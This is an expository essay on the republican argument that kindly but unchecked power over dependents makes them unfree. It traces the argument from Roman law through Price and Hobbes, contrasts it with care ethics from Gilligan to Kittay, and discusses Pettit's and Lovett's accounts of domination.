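# The republican objection to benevolent protection: why kindness does not justify unchecked power over dependents

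## What the objection says and where it began

In political philosophy, republicanism is the tradition that defines freedom as not being subject to another's unchecked power. Republicans therefore hold that people who depend on a benevolent protector are unfree while his power over them is unchecked, however well he treats them. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master feeds him well, never beats him, and lets him work, travel and speak as he pleases. Even if this continues until the slave dies of old age, and nobody ever stops him from doing anything he wants to do, republicans would say he was unfree because his master always had the power to stop him.

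The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of slaves whose master has a legal right to whip them for fun but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means being left alone, these slaves have a good measure of it, a conclusion that some people find deeply counterintuitive.

Republicans object to even a kindly master because his slave does everything by permission. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the republican tradition, illustrates this in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). A person stands before several open doors, beside a doorkeeper who can shut any of them whenever he likes. She may walk through whichever door she chooses, but only because the doorkeeper lets her, so he is in charge. Pettit's modern counterparts of the kindly master are a husband whose law or culture gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who can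 fire people at will. Either may be thoroughly benevolent and may even wish that he did not have the power.

### The argument in steps

1. A dependent can act as he wishes only while the protector is willing to let him.
2. Whoever can act only while someone else is willing is subject to that person's will.
3. Someone who is subject to another's will is unfree.
4. Kindness changes what the protector wants to do with his power. It leaves the dependent just as subject to his will as before.
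5. So a remedy for the unfreedom has to change the power. Better treatment will not do it.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. A person who defines freedom as the absence of interference can accept steps 1, 2 and 4 and still reject the conclusion, as most of the argument's historical opponents did. Step 5 leaves open which change to make. For a slave the obvious change is to abolish the relationship, but a patient or an employee may need the protector, so republicans usually propose a way to challenge the protector and a way to leave. The argument also does not rank freedom above everything else. Pettit allows that non-domination may not be the only value worth having, so a republican can agree that the kindly master's slave is much better off than the cruel master's slave.

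The argument needs a small vocabulary, which one workplace is enough to illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interference | Removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to | An employer tells staff that anyone who talks to a newspaper will lose a month's pay |
| Unchecked power | Power to interfere that its holder can use at will | The employer can dismiss anyone, on any day, for any reason |
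| Domination | Being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it | Under that employer, a clerk talks to newspapers for thirty years and keeps her job |
| Non-domination | The absence of domination, which is how republicans define freedom | A clerk elsewhere talks to the same newspapers, and her employer has no power to punish her for it |
| Protector and dependent | The party that meets an important need, and the party that relies on it to do so | The employer pays the wage, and the clerk has no other income |
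| Contestation | A dependent's effective ability to challenge a decision before someone who can overrule the protector | The clerk takes her dismissal to a tribunal that can reinstate her |
| Exit | Leaving a protector for an acceptable alternative at a bearable cost | The clerk finds similar work nearby at similar pay |

The example of the outspoken employee and the account of interference both come from Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026). The table uses "unchecked" where older writers and many recent ones use "arbitrary", a word that causes confusion. As Pettit points out, an arbitrary power of interference is one that its holder can use at will, which is a matter of fact. The kindly master has such a power even though he never does anything capricious. "A power of arbitrary interference", by contrast, suggests interference that is unjust or capricious, which is a moral judgement.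 Readers who confuse the two phrases conclude that the republican definition of freedom contains a hidden moral judgement.

Protection against such power comes in degrees and is never perfect. Pettit considers it sufficient when people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test.

### Three complaints that resemble it

The republican objection to the kindly master is supposed to hold even if there is excellent reason to expect him to stay kind. Most people first worry that he won't, or that he may fall into debt and sell the slave, or die and leave him to a brutal nephew. That worry is sensible, but it is a prediction, and better evidence about the master's character could answer it. The historian Quentin Skinner insists on the difference in *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2002), a lecture on English opponents of the crown.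 He says these writers held that awareness of living under someone's power to interfere limits liberty in itself, which is different from the obvious point that possible interference makes liberty less secure.

In a footnote to the same lecture, Skinner writes that people who know their absolute ruler will never in fact interfere are under no constraint. He suggests a formula in which the pressure on a subject equals the probability of interference multiplied by its expected harmfulness. If the probability is zero, so is the pressure, and a slave who is certain that his master will never interfere has lost no freedom. Skinner reached this conclusion because in 2002 he located the loss of freedom in self-censorship, because people who know that they depend on someone's goodwill watch what they say. Pettit locates the loss in the power itself, so a person who finds out only afterwards that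 someone had such power over him was unfree at the time, although he felt no pressure. By the time of *Liberty as Independence* (2025), Skinner was basing the claim on status as well. He held that people with a beneficent master are unfree while they are subject to his will, even if he neither interferes nor threatens to, so their unfreedom doesn't depend on the probability of interference. The two versions of the objection therefore differ over whether people under a perfectly reliable protector are unfree, and later philosophers argued about this case at length.

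The republican objection also differs from the objection to paternalism. Paternalism means overriding someone's choices for that person's own good. A master who lets his slave drink himself to death is not doing that, but he still dominates the slave. Paternalism can also occur without domination. Skinner points out that restrictions on a free person's choices need not take away his standing. For example, a seat-belt law overrides the choice of a citizen who dislikes it for her own good, but she can vote against the people who passed it and challenge it in court.

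Cruelty is the easiest of the three to separate, because the kindly master is by definition not cruel. Two owners with the same legal powers dominate their slaves equally, even if one also starves and flogs his. The flogging is a further wrong, and on most views a far worse one. Ending flogging everywhere would do a great deal of good, but it would leave each owner free to decide everything else.

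### From Roman law to the English Civil War

The contrast behind the objection comes from the Digest, the compilation of Roman legal writings made for the emperor Justinian in the sixth century. Its opening chapters on persons divide everyone into free people and slaves, and define slavery as an institution by which someone is, contrary to nature, subject to another's dominion. The jurists add that some people are in their own power and others are in the power of someone else, as slaves are in the power of their masters. Skinner draws on this to define a free person as someone under nobody else's dominion. Roman historians applied the same idea to politics. Livy has a Greek spokesman describe true liberty as the condition of a people that stands by itself and does not depend on the will of others.

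Valentina Arena, a historian of Rome, thinks later readers confused two concepts that the jurists kept separate. She explains in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome* (2025) that a slave was in his master's *dominium*, meaning that the master owned him, while a son was in his father's *potestas*, or power. The son could own nothing in his own right, and in principle his father could put him to death. Yet Romans counted the son as free, and in public life he was independent. Arena retells a story about a consul whose father rode up to him without dismounting. The consul's attendant ordered the old man off his horse, and the father obeyed and praised his son for it.

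If Arena is right, Roman law gives less support to step 3 than its admirers have supposed. A grown son with a kind father fits the pattern of the kindly master almost perfectly, but no Roman lawyer would have called him a slave. The general principle that any subjection to another's will is unfreedom comes more from the historians and their early modern readers.

She makes a similar correction about *arbitrium*, the root of "arbitrary". In the late Republic it usually meant a judgement or decision. The typical *arbiter* settled disputes by his sense of fairness, without the strict formulas that bound a judge, and Romans trusted him to do it well because he was a good man. In such cases they relied on the decision-maker's virtue for safety, and did not discuss giving the people under his power any control over that power. Later republicans refused to rely on virtue in this way.

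English lawyers met the Roman definitions in medieval books of common law, above all in Henry de Bracton's treatise of about 1260, which borrowed the Digest's wording. The first English translations of Tacitus, Livy and Sallust appeared between 1591 and 1608. Members of Parliament soon used both the legal and the historical texts against the royal prerogative, the king's claim to a discretionary power to imprison people without trial and to raise money without Parliament's consent. They had plenty of actual interference to complain about, including forced loans and imprisonment without cause shown, but Skinner finds a further argument in the debates of 1610 and 1628. If the king may take away property or liberty whenever he judges it necessary, then his subjects hold them by his grace and not by right, even in years when he takes nothing. Thomas Hedley told the Commons in 1610 that such a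 prerogative confuses a free man with a bound slave. Henry Sherfield said in 1628 that a freeman whom the king can imprison without cause is worse off than a villein, or serf, who at least has personal liberty.

The pamphleteer Henry Parker came closest to discussing the kindly master. Writing in 1640 against Ship Money, a levy that Charles I had extended to the whole country, he allowed that the king might use his discretion well, but argued that this made no difference. If the English can only "presume well of our Princes", he asked, how does their condition differ from that of the most abject slaves? Two years later he applied the same reasoning to the royal veto, which made every law that Parliament might want to pass depend on one man's will. The Act that abolished the monarchy in 1649 repeated the charge, stating that the prerogative had served to "enslave the subject".

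These writers took a second argument, about character, from Tacitus. He describes Roman senators competing to propose the most abject motions in front of the emperor Tiberius, who despised them for it. No one had threatened them; they did it because they knew they depended on him. Hedley predicted that Englishmen would likewise lose heart and work less hard once they could not be sure of keeping what they earned. This causal argument is in one respect weaker than the argument from status, because it applies only where people know of the power and are unsure how its holder will react. A master whose slaves trusted him completely might produce no flatterers.

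### Colonies, wives and the rival definition

According to Skinner, liberty as independence became the official creed of the English state after the revolution of 1688, and critics could then appeal to it against the state. Richard Price, a dissenting minister, did so on behalf of the American colonists in his *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776). In a sequel, *Additional Observations* (1777), he states the objection to benevolent protection plainly. People under the power of masters, he writes, "cannot be denominated free however equitably and kindly they may be treated", and he applies the same principle to communities. A colony under a mild imperial government may enjoy a good deal of liberty in practice, but Price thinks this is only an indulgence, because the colony has no control over the will that allows it.

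Others applied the same reasoning to marriage. Eighteenth-century law gave a husband control over his wife, and a considerate husband kept that control however rarely he used it. Cécile Laborde (2025), in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, lists Judith Drake, Mary Astell and Sarah Chapone among the women who attacked the submission of wives. Mary Wollstonecraft, who published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, is the best known of these writers. In Skinner's reading, she wanted independence for women as the best means to their equality and to a more democratic society for everyone, which makes her case broader than Price's.

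By then a rival definition was more than a century old. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) just after the execution of Charles I, and Skinner reads its account of liberty as a deliberate reply to the parliamentarians. Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external impediments. A man held in a room by walls or chains is unfree to leave, while a man too ill to get out of bed merely lacks the ability. On this definition the kindly master's slave is free to do anything that nobody physically prevents him from doing, and the subjects of a king are free wherever the law is silent. Hobbes concluded that freedom is the same under a monarchy as under a popular government. His reason, as Laborde summarises it, was that independence from all subjection is impossible. People who want security have to hand over their rights to a sovereign, so it is pointless for them to complain about being subject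 to one.

In Hobbes's version, a person is unfree only when something blocks what that person wants to do. This implies, as Isaiah Berlin later objected, that a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. The version that won general acceptance was less strict, and treated threats as well as physical obstacles as restraints. Its most famous advocate is Jeremy Bentham, who insisted in the 1770s that liberty is only the absence of restraint. Skinner denies that this was a sudden breakthrough. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf and his followers had brought Hobbes's idea to the law schools of Switzerland and Germany, and English lawyers had been reading them in translation for decades.

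Bentham's reasons differed from Hobbes's. The historian David Wootton, reviewing Skinner's book in *Conflicting ideas of liberty* for Engelsberg Ideas, describes a view that what matters is the population's welfare and happiness. On this view, natural rights are nonsense, as Bentham called them, and representative government is worth having only so far as its policies make people happier. Someone who believes this judges a master by whether he is good for the people under him, and so has no reason to object to a benevolent one.

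Price's pamphlet brought the two definitions into open conflict. In his chapter *The New View Affirmed* (2025), Skinner names the lawyers John Lind and Richard Hey as the first of Price's critics to use the new definition, followed by Adam Ferguson, John Wesley and later William Paley. These critics said that Price had confused being unfree with having freedom that is not secure, and they rejected his belief in natural rights that nobody can give away. They also called his definition of slavery morally indefensible because, they argued, the chief horror of slavery is being someone's property, and the colonists were nobody's property.

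The charge about slavery was fair. It agrees with what Arena finds in the Roman jurists, and it shows how much the colonists' rhetoric relied on the suffering of others. But Price could have dropped the word "slave" and kept every step of his argument. The charge about security is more serious. Price had called liberty under a mild despot "precarious", which sounds like a remark about risk, so a critic could reply that the colonists were still free and only at risk of losing their freedom. To resist that reply, a republican has to say what is wrong with the master's power apart from the chance that he will use it. Price answered that people must hold liberty by right, but this did little to answer critics who did not believe in such rights.

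Paley's own complaint, in 1785, was that definitions like Price's make freedom depend on something "unattainable in experience" and so raise hopes that no government can satisfy. The complaint has some force, because everyone who lives in a state is under a power that could crush them. Republicans usually reply that citizens who share in making the law are not under an alien will, which is why Wootton sums up Skinner's position as "no democracy, no liberty". Neither Wootton nor Laborde thinks this reply fully works, because a person in a permanent minority may find the majority's will quite alien. Pettit also credits Paley with an early version of the charge that republicans make freedom all or nothing. He answers that domination varies with how easily and how severely the powerful party can interfere. Laborde wonders whether this answer abandons the sharp Roman distinction between the free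 and the unfree.

Historians had often attributed the older idea's defeat to the rise of commercial society. Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* that the cause was instead "panic about democracy". Revolutionaries in America and France had justified themselves by saying that free people must live as equal citizens under their own rule, and British conservatives needed a way to discredit the demand. Defining freedom so that a well-governed subject is already free gave them one. Samuel Moyn (2025), in *Free From What?*, quotes Skinner's estimate that the change took less than twenty years, from the late 1770s into the 1790s. The older idea survived at the margins, among English socialists and in Marx's talk of wage slavery.

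Wootton doubts that the two camps were ever so distinct. He lists about a dozen British texts that Skinner omits and that do not fit this division. Thomas Rutherforth, for instance, lecturing in the 1750s, held that individuals can have civil liberty under an absolute monarch who rules by law for the common good, but can rely on keeping it only where the society governs itself. He defined liberty in nearly the same way as Price's critics, but reached a conclusion about government that Price would have welcomed. Wootton also reports an objection that John Locke, whom Skinner now places at the centre of the tradition, spoke of independence only when describing life without government. If these criticisms are sound, the older idea was less dominant before 1776 than Skinner maintains, though his account of why it became dangerous afterwards could still be right.

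### Who counted as free

Many people who used the argument had no intention of extending it to everyone. George Washington owned slaves while he fought for independence, and the clergyman Josiah Tucker remarked that the colonists did not object to slavery as long as they were free themselves and could enslave others. Skinner acknowledges that in the period he studies, this kind of liberty belonged largely to a small male elite. Moyn objects that the proud independence of such men rested on the women and slaves they controlled. Some Romans said this openly. Arena quotes Scipio Africanus tracing liberty to *imperium*, the power to command others, although she also quotes Cato the Elder, who wanted all citizens to share the same liberty and compete only for honour.

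None of this refutes the argument, whose steps apply to a slave in Virginia at least as well as to a taxpayer in Boston. Laborde adds that Renaissance Florence was republican but not a slave society, that colonial Brazil was a slave society but not republican, and that liberals who rejected liberty as independence were often just as silent about the millions enslaved across the Atlantic. But she thinks the tradition's favourite example, the benevolent master, did harm. It made dependence look like the main evil of slavery, when owners were selling people, breaking up their families and killing them, and it may have helped to keep those facts out of view. Respectable people also used the old idea that servitude makes people servile to claim that Black people and women were not yet ready for freedom.

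Her last criticism is that writers who feared having a master came to distrust all personal dependence and praised the citizen who needed nobody. But that citizen depended every day on women, who had raised him and went on feeding and looking after him, even though the law put them in his power. Laborde concludes that the tradition should have opposed lopsided, arbitrary power rather than dependence itself.

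## The care-based view of dependence, 1982 to 1999

Feminist philosophers had been criticising the ideal of the self-sufficient citizen since the 1980s, long before Laborde did, and some of them developed the ethics of care, a moral theory centred on the people who looked after that citizen. Its adherents take a care-based view of dependence, on which everyone depends on others for part of life, and what matters is how well and how responsively those others meet their needs. Republicans set aside a protector's kindness to examine the protector's power, while care ethicists think that the kindness, if it is competent and attentive, is most of what there is to examine.

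### Gilligan, Noddings and Tronto

The care-based view began with a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked moral reasoning on a scale that ran from avoiding punishment, through following convention, to applying universal principles. Girls and women tended to score lower on it, but Kohlberg had built the scale from data on boys and men. Carol Gilligan, who had studied under him, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that many women reasoned just as well but focused on who would get hurt and which relationships would survive.

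Her best-known example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells, uses one of Kohlberg's test questions, whether a man called Heinz should steal an overpriced drug that he cannot afford and that would save his wife's life. A boy, Jake, says yes, because the right to life outweighs the right to property. A girl, Amy, says no, because Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament. She is confident that the druggist would help if someone explained the situation to him.

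Critics have questioned Gilligan's methods, and even by her own later count only about half of women reasoned as Amy did, though men rarely did. The philosophical point does not depend on these numbers. Amy noticed that the wife will still need somebody next month, which Jake's ranking of rights leaves out. But she also made the wife's life depend on the druggist's goodwill, and a republican would object that nobody's life should depend on another person's goodwill.

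In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings described good care. The carer attends to the other person on his own terms, puts her own motives aside and acts on his behalf. She must not project herself onto him, so a carer who gives an old man what she would want in his place is caring badly. For Noddings, caring is also complete only when he responds to it. She rejected universal principles because she thought that what counts as care depends on the particular person. The old man's response therefore works as a kind of check on his carer, but a weak one, since it has an effect only if she pays attention to it.

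Joan Tronto, a political theorist, was less trusting. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divided care into attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness, which includes seeing the recipient's position as the recipient sees it and recognising that carers can abuse people. She also coined "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of people who can buy care and never have to ask whether it is any good. Tronto thought all humans need care, but that the way societies distribute it reinforces subordination. Clifford (2013), in *When Care and Violence Converge*, highlights her claim that conflict is likely at every stage of care.

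These writers treat dependence as normal because everyone goes through at least one period of utter dependence, as the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay (1995) pointed out, and illness or accident can bring on another at any time. Any culture that lasts longer than a generation has to care for its dependents. A theory of freedom designed for self-sufficient adults therefore doesn't cover anyone's whole life. If being subject to another's will is enough to make a person unfree, then everyone starts life unfree and many people end it that way. A republican can accept this, but then has to explain what we learn by calling a well-loved baby unfree.

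### Goodin on vulnerability and exploitation

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin reached a similar starting point from outside care ethics. He argued that vulnerability, rather than the promises or contracts usually cited, is the source of people's special duties to their families, friends and clients. On his account, if your choices particularly affect someone's interests, you have a special responsibility to protect those interests, to the extent that the person depends on you. Since many people to whom we have promised nothing depend on us, our duties reach much further than we tend to think, and he held that the welfare state is a good way of carrying some of them out.

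A duty of this kind gives the dependent no way to enforce it. Goodin went further in *Reasons for Welfare* (1988), defending the welfare state as a protection for needy people against exploitation by those with discretionary control over what they need. On his account, a dependent is exploitable when four conditions hold together: the protector has more power in the relationship, the dependent needs what the protector supplies to protect some vital interest, no one else supplies it, and the protector has discretion over whether and how to supply it.

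Gilligan's druggist meets all four conditions. Exploitation requires all of them, so removing any one prevents it, whether or not the druggist is a decent man.

| Condition | How to remove it | What this would mean for Heinz's wife |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal power | Give the dependent something that the protector cannot do without | Patients buy as a group, and the druggist would go bankrupt without their custom |
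| Vital need | Make the dependent able to manage without the resource | An operation cures her, so she no longer needs the drug |
| Single source | Provide an independent alternative | A second druggist sells the same drug at a price Heinz can pay |
| Discretion | Bind the protector by a rule that the dependent can enforce | The law makes the druggist sell at a fixed price to anyone with a prescription |

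The second druggist gives her what republicans call exit. The enforceable price comes close to contestation, because it lets her appeal to an authority above the druggist. Goodin most emphasized removing discretion. His *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (1985) observed that politicians who urged people to rely on themselves were in practice telling them to rely on their families. A family necessarily has discretion over what it gives. An official who administers welfare rights need not have any, so a clerk who dislikes a pensioner still has to pay her.

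The remedies have limits. Adding a second druggist does not give customers an independent source if the two fix prices together. Discretion is also much harder to remove from personal care than from payments, because a statute can set the amount of a pension but can hardly specify how gently someone should lift a woman out of the bath. Goodin's reason for wanting the remedies also differs from the republican one. He was worried about exploitation, which is a misuse of power, so his argument gives less reason to object to a protector who would certainly never exploit anyone.

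### Kittay on unequal power

Kittay wrote about personal care. Her daughter Sesha has severe intellectual disabilities and cerebral palsy, cannot speak, and needs help with everything. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay asked what equality could mean for Sesha and for the people who look after her. John Rawls, the most influential political philosopher of the period, had described equal citizens as people who can take part in social cooperation over a complete life. Sesha cannot do that, and although her carers can, they have to put someone else's needs before their own, which leaves them at a disadvantage against people who have only themselves to think about.

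Kittay called her remedy doulia, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. She argued that society likewise owes support to everyone who cares for a dependent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted to add to Rawls's theory a principle that people should receive care according to need and give it according to capacity, and that institutions should provide resources and opportunities for those who do the caring.

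Kittay's argument about power also starts from the relationship between a helpless person and their carer. The carer has far more power, and no reform will change this, because it follows from the helplessness. If unequal power were unjust in itself, every parent would commit an injustice by caring for a newborn. Kittay concluded that unequal power is compatible with justice and that only certain uses of it are unjust. She called these uses domination, meaning the exercise of power over another person against that person's interests and for morally illegitimate purposes.

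Republicans hold that having unchecked power over someone is already domination. By Kittay's definition, however, a master who never acts against his slave's interests does not dominate him.

Kittay had another way to condemn that master, however. She distinguished between dependence that comes from the human condition and dependence that social arrangements create. A wife who does all the caring at home, and so has to rely on her husband's goodwill for money, is in a position of subjection that different arrangements would have spared her. The same reasoning applies to a slave, since nothing about him requires a master. Kittay and the republicans can therefore agree about most of the standard republican examples. Their real disagreement is about people who would need a protector under any social arrangements.

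Even there, her argument about the newborn refutes the claim that unequal power is always unjust, but it does not quite answer the republicans, who object to unchecked power. A nurse in intensive care has enormous power over an unconscious patient, but she answers to a supervisor, keeps a written record of what she does, and belongs to a profession whose governing body can bar her from practising. A republican can regard her power as legitimate without supposing that she and the patient are equals.

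To answer this, Kittay would have to say that such checks are unnecessary, or that they cannot reach far enough into a home. Her later remarks suggest the second answer. In *When Caring Is Just and Justice Is Caring* (2001), she called the trust that people place in a carer not to abuse her power "enormous". As safeguards, she proposed the virtue of care, which ties the carer to the dependent by an emotional bond, and a society organised so that such bonds can grow. In a podcast interview, *Disability, dependency, and care*, she said that the state should stay "pretty far away" from the caring relationships themselves. Others who accept unequal relationships want more law than this. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), the legal theorist Martha Fineman says that it is even desirable for some relationships, such as that of parent and child, to be unequal, but that the law must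 carefully define their limits.

### A mother and her daughter

Suppose Margaret is eighty-four and clear-headed, but since a stroke she cannot walk or dress without help. Her daughter Helen gave up a job to move in with her. Helen has learned to lift her safely, asks her every morning what she would like to do, and drives her to see her friends on Thursdays. Helen also keeps the bank card and the house keys. Nobody from outside ever checks on them, though nothing has gone wrong in six years.

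A care ethicist would approve of almost everything here. Helen has all four of Tronto's qualities, and Margaret responds to her warmly. But Helen herself lacks support, since she has no income and nobody to take over when she is ill. Kittay would say that society is failing Helen and should pay her and provide relief.

Goodin could agree that Helen is doing her duty and still point out that Margaret is exploitable, because she meets all four of his conditions. Some remedies are cheap. Margaret's pension could go into an account she controls, and the local authority could give her a right to home help, so Helen would no longer be her only source of help.

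A republican would find no fault with Helen's conduct either, but would say that her mother, Margaret, sees her friends only with Helen's permission. The republican would add that Margaret needs someone to appeal to who could overrule Helen, and somewhere else she could bear to live. All of this would be equally true if Helen were efficient and cold. Republicans can call the cold carer worse on other grounds, but their theory of freedom does not help them explain why. A care ethicist would notice the difference between a kind carer and a cold one before anything else.

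The care-based view has a weak point too, because it relies on Helen's attentiveness to reveal what her mother needs. Clifford argues that people only partly understand each other and themselves, so even well-meant care is often misguided. If Margaret has come to dread the Thursday outings, Helen will find out only if she notices or Margaret tells her, and Margaret may prefer not to tell her.

### Silvers's warning and Kittay's answer

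The philosopher Anita Silvers explained why someone in Margaret's position might keep quiet. In *Reconciling Equality to Difference* (1995), she argued that replacing equality with caring or trust repeats the repression of people who are already marginalised. Helpers choose how they are willing to help, while the person who needs help can only take it or go without. She has to profess incompetence to qualify for help and be agreeable to keep receiving it. Silvers wrote that for dependent people "submissiveness remains the price of good treatment". She thought the structure of a helping relationship invites the marginalisation of the dependent person.

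This is close to what Tacitus saw in the Roman senate, except that it doesn't require a tyrant. It is enough for Margaret to feel that complaining about the Thursdays would be ungrateful, even though she has no reason to fear Helen.

Many disabled activists, including Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, had already concluded that independence means making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. On this model, Margaret would employ her assistants and could dismiss them. Their assistance would be a tool for her to use, and she would no longer have to be grateful for it.

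Kittay (2011) answers critics of this kind, though not Silvers by name, in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*. She concedes that carers control the smallest details of another person's life, which can be oppressive, and that turning a disabled person into a supplicant is at odds with dignity. But she thinks making independence the goal is the wrong response. It offers nothing to Sesha, whom no accommodation or anti-discrimination law could make self-supporting. It also hides the people who do the washing and dressing, who become mere instruments of someone else's independence, so trying to end one oppression creates another. And if autonomy is the norm for every relationship, paternalism is the only alternative for those who fall short of it. Kittay prefers cooperative and respectful relationships in which nobody needs to be ashamed of depending on someone.

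Her example is the comedian Richard Pryor, who told an interviewer that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never been able to trust anyone, but he learned to once he could not cross a room without help. The story shows that dependence can be good for a person, but it is less useful against Silvers, because a famous comedian could presumably replace a helper he did not trust.

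Silvers and Kittay were partly arguing about different people. Silvers was writing about adults who could run their own lives with the right assistance, and she allowed that a dependent stance may suit someone who is truly incompetent. Kittay was thinking of her daughter, Sesha, and she agreed that unjust institutions create many sorts of unnecessary dependence. Margaret is the kind of person Silvers had in mind, and a right to choose her own helpers would do a lot for her. Sesha cannot dismiss a carer or make a complaint, so on Kittay's account her safety depends mainly on the character of the people around her and on how well society supports them.

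## Pettit's revival of the argument, 1996 to 2014

While Kittay was arguing that a dependent's safety rests largely on her carers' character, Philip Pettit was building a theory of freedom in which the character of the powerful hardly matters. He and the criminologist John Braithwaite had used an early version in a 1990 book on criminal justice. By 1996 he was calling freedom "antipower", which Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, explains as the ability to command non-interference. People could get this ability from the rule of law, regulation of the powerful, and welfare policies that gave them the means to resist. Pettit renamed the idea non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997) and revised it in *On the People's Terms* (2012) and *Just Freedom* (2014).

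### Three conditions for domination

Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one agent dominates another if the first has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other could make.

Suppose George looks after an inheritance for his niece Clara. She is twenty-three, has no other income, and under her father's will cannot touch the money until she is thirty. George pays her rent and university fees, has never refused a reasonable request, and would be ashamed to bully anyone.

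George has a capacity to interfere, because he could stop the money if Clara did something he disliked. Pettit does not count every influence as interference. If George offers Clara a car for studying law, she can turn it down and still have every option she had before. If he says he will stop paying her rent unless she studies law, he replaces the option of studying history with the worse option of studying history without a home. The capacity also has to belong to an agent. Illness and poverty limit what people can do and often leave them at someone's mercy, but they are not agents and so do not dominate anyone.

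George's power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense because he can use it at will. Pettit distinguishes arbitrary power from a power of arbitrary interference, and a person can have either without the other. George has complete discretion but never interferes unreasonably. A customs officer required by a foolish law to burn every foreign novel interferes unreasonably, but has no discretion and therefore no arbitrary power.

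The words "certain choices" mean that one person can dominate another in some matters and not in others. George has power over where Clara lives and what she studies, but not over how she votes, because the ballot is secret.

These conditions don't require the relationship to last, so Pettit thinks even a mugger dominates his victim for a minute or two. In 2010 Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often written with him, added a condition of dependency. In Blunt's summary, the weaker party must be unable to leave without unreasonably severe consequences. Clara meets that condition too, as nearly everyone with a protector does.

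In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit also requires the dominating agent to be aware of his power. Suppose George has never read the will and believes that the bank must pay Clara regardless of his wishes. He has the material means to stop the money, but Pettit says that George lacks the power to do so and therefore does not dominate her. Whether Clara knew what the will said would make no difference.

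This result is surprising in a theory on which freedom cannot depend on a protector's state of mind. Clara becomes unfree on the day George reads the will, even if he has no more wish to interfere than before. Pettit reasons that ignorance affects what a person is able to do, while kindness affects only what he is willing to do. That is plausible as an account of ability, since a man who does not know the combination of a safe cannot open it, even though he can turn the dial. Pettit grants that a hidden power is likely to come to light, but until it does he sees only a likely possibility of domination. The distinction may be little comfort to Clara, since her position depends on George not opening an envelope, just as it would otherwise depend on his temper.

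### When power counts as unchecked

Republicans agree that George's power would not be arbitrary if it were subject to the right sort of check, but they have proposed three different tests for which checks qualify.

In his 1997 book, Pettit held that power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it. He meant the interests that people avow or would readily avow, as he put it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), so a protector's opinion of what is good for them does not settle what their interests are. George follows Clara's interests closely because he wants to, but nothing forces him to, so his power over her is still arbitrary.

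By 2012 Pettit preferred "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", and his test was whether people themselves control the power they are subject to. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* retells his example. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads for them that evening, Bob refuses. He interferes with her, but on terms she set and can change, so he does not dominate her.

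In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett (2012) disagreed with Pettit and argued for a procedural test. On his account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The people subject to the power need not have had any say in them.

George is equally kind under each of the following arrangements, but the tests give different verdicts.

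| Arrangement | Does anything force George to track Clara's interests? | Does Clara control his power? | Do effective public rules constrain it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The will leaves everything to George's judgement | No | No | No |
| A retired judge, whom Clara has never heard of, secretly reverses any decision that goes against the interests she would avow | Yes | No | No |
| George's brothers publish fixed rules that suit the family business, and a court enforces them to the letter | No | No | Yes |
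| Clara sets enforceable terms herself and can replace George at a month's notice | Yes, if her interests are what she says they are | Yes | Yes, since both of them know the terms |

The secret judge makes the interests test look too easy to pass. Clara now depends on the judge's goodwill instead of George's. Someone could supervise the judge, and someone else that supervisor, but the series has to end either with a person whom everyone simply trusts or with Clara. Samuel Arnold and John Harris nevertheless defend a version of this test, on which power must track what is good for everyone as citizens, and call it Pettit's earliest and best view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports Lovett's objection that this leaves republicans with nothing to discuss except the common good. People also disagree about what the common good is, so some of them will always experience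 its enforcement as somebody else's will. Whether Pettit ever held such a view is disputed. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism, he never defined arbitrary power as unjust power, though some passages of the 1997 book may have suggested that he did.

The brothers' rules are a small version of Lovett's own example, in which a dominant group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thought this would reduce the domination of everybody else. In 2010 he had even said that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, might have stopped being a system of domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. It would still have been oppressive, but for other reasons.

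Lovett is right that rules help. Clara can now plan her life without regard to George's moods. Even a harsh rule can reduce someone's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who could harass his neighbour however he liked until a new law allowed him to use only the stocks and not the whip. But Clara's uncles wrote their rules without consulting her, and she is now subject to their will in roughly the way she was to George's. In *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), Lovett makes the more acceptable claim that any public constraint on one person's ability to frustrate another's choices may count towards reducing domination.

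Rules that nobody can bend may still govern too much. If they fixed Clara's bedtime and breakfast, few people would want to live as she did, however impartially the court applied them. In 2003 Pettit held that non-arbitrary law restricts choice only as natural obstacles do, without taking away freedom itself. Most republicans therefore need to value non-interference separately or give it a subordinate place in their account of freedom, and they have not agreed on which.

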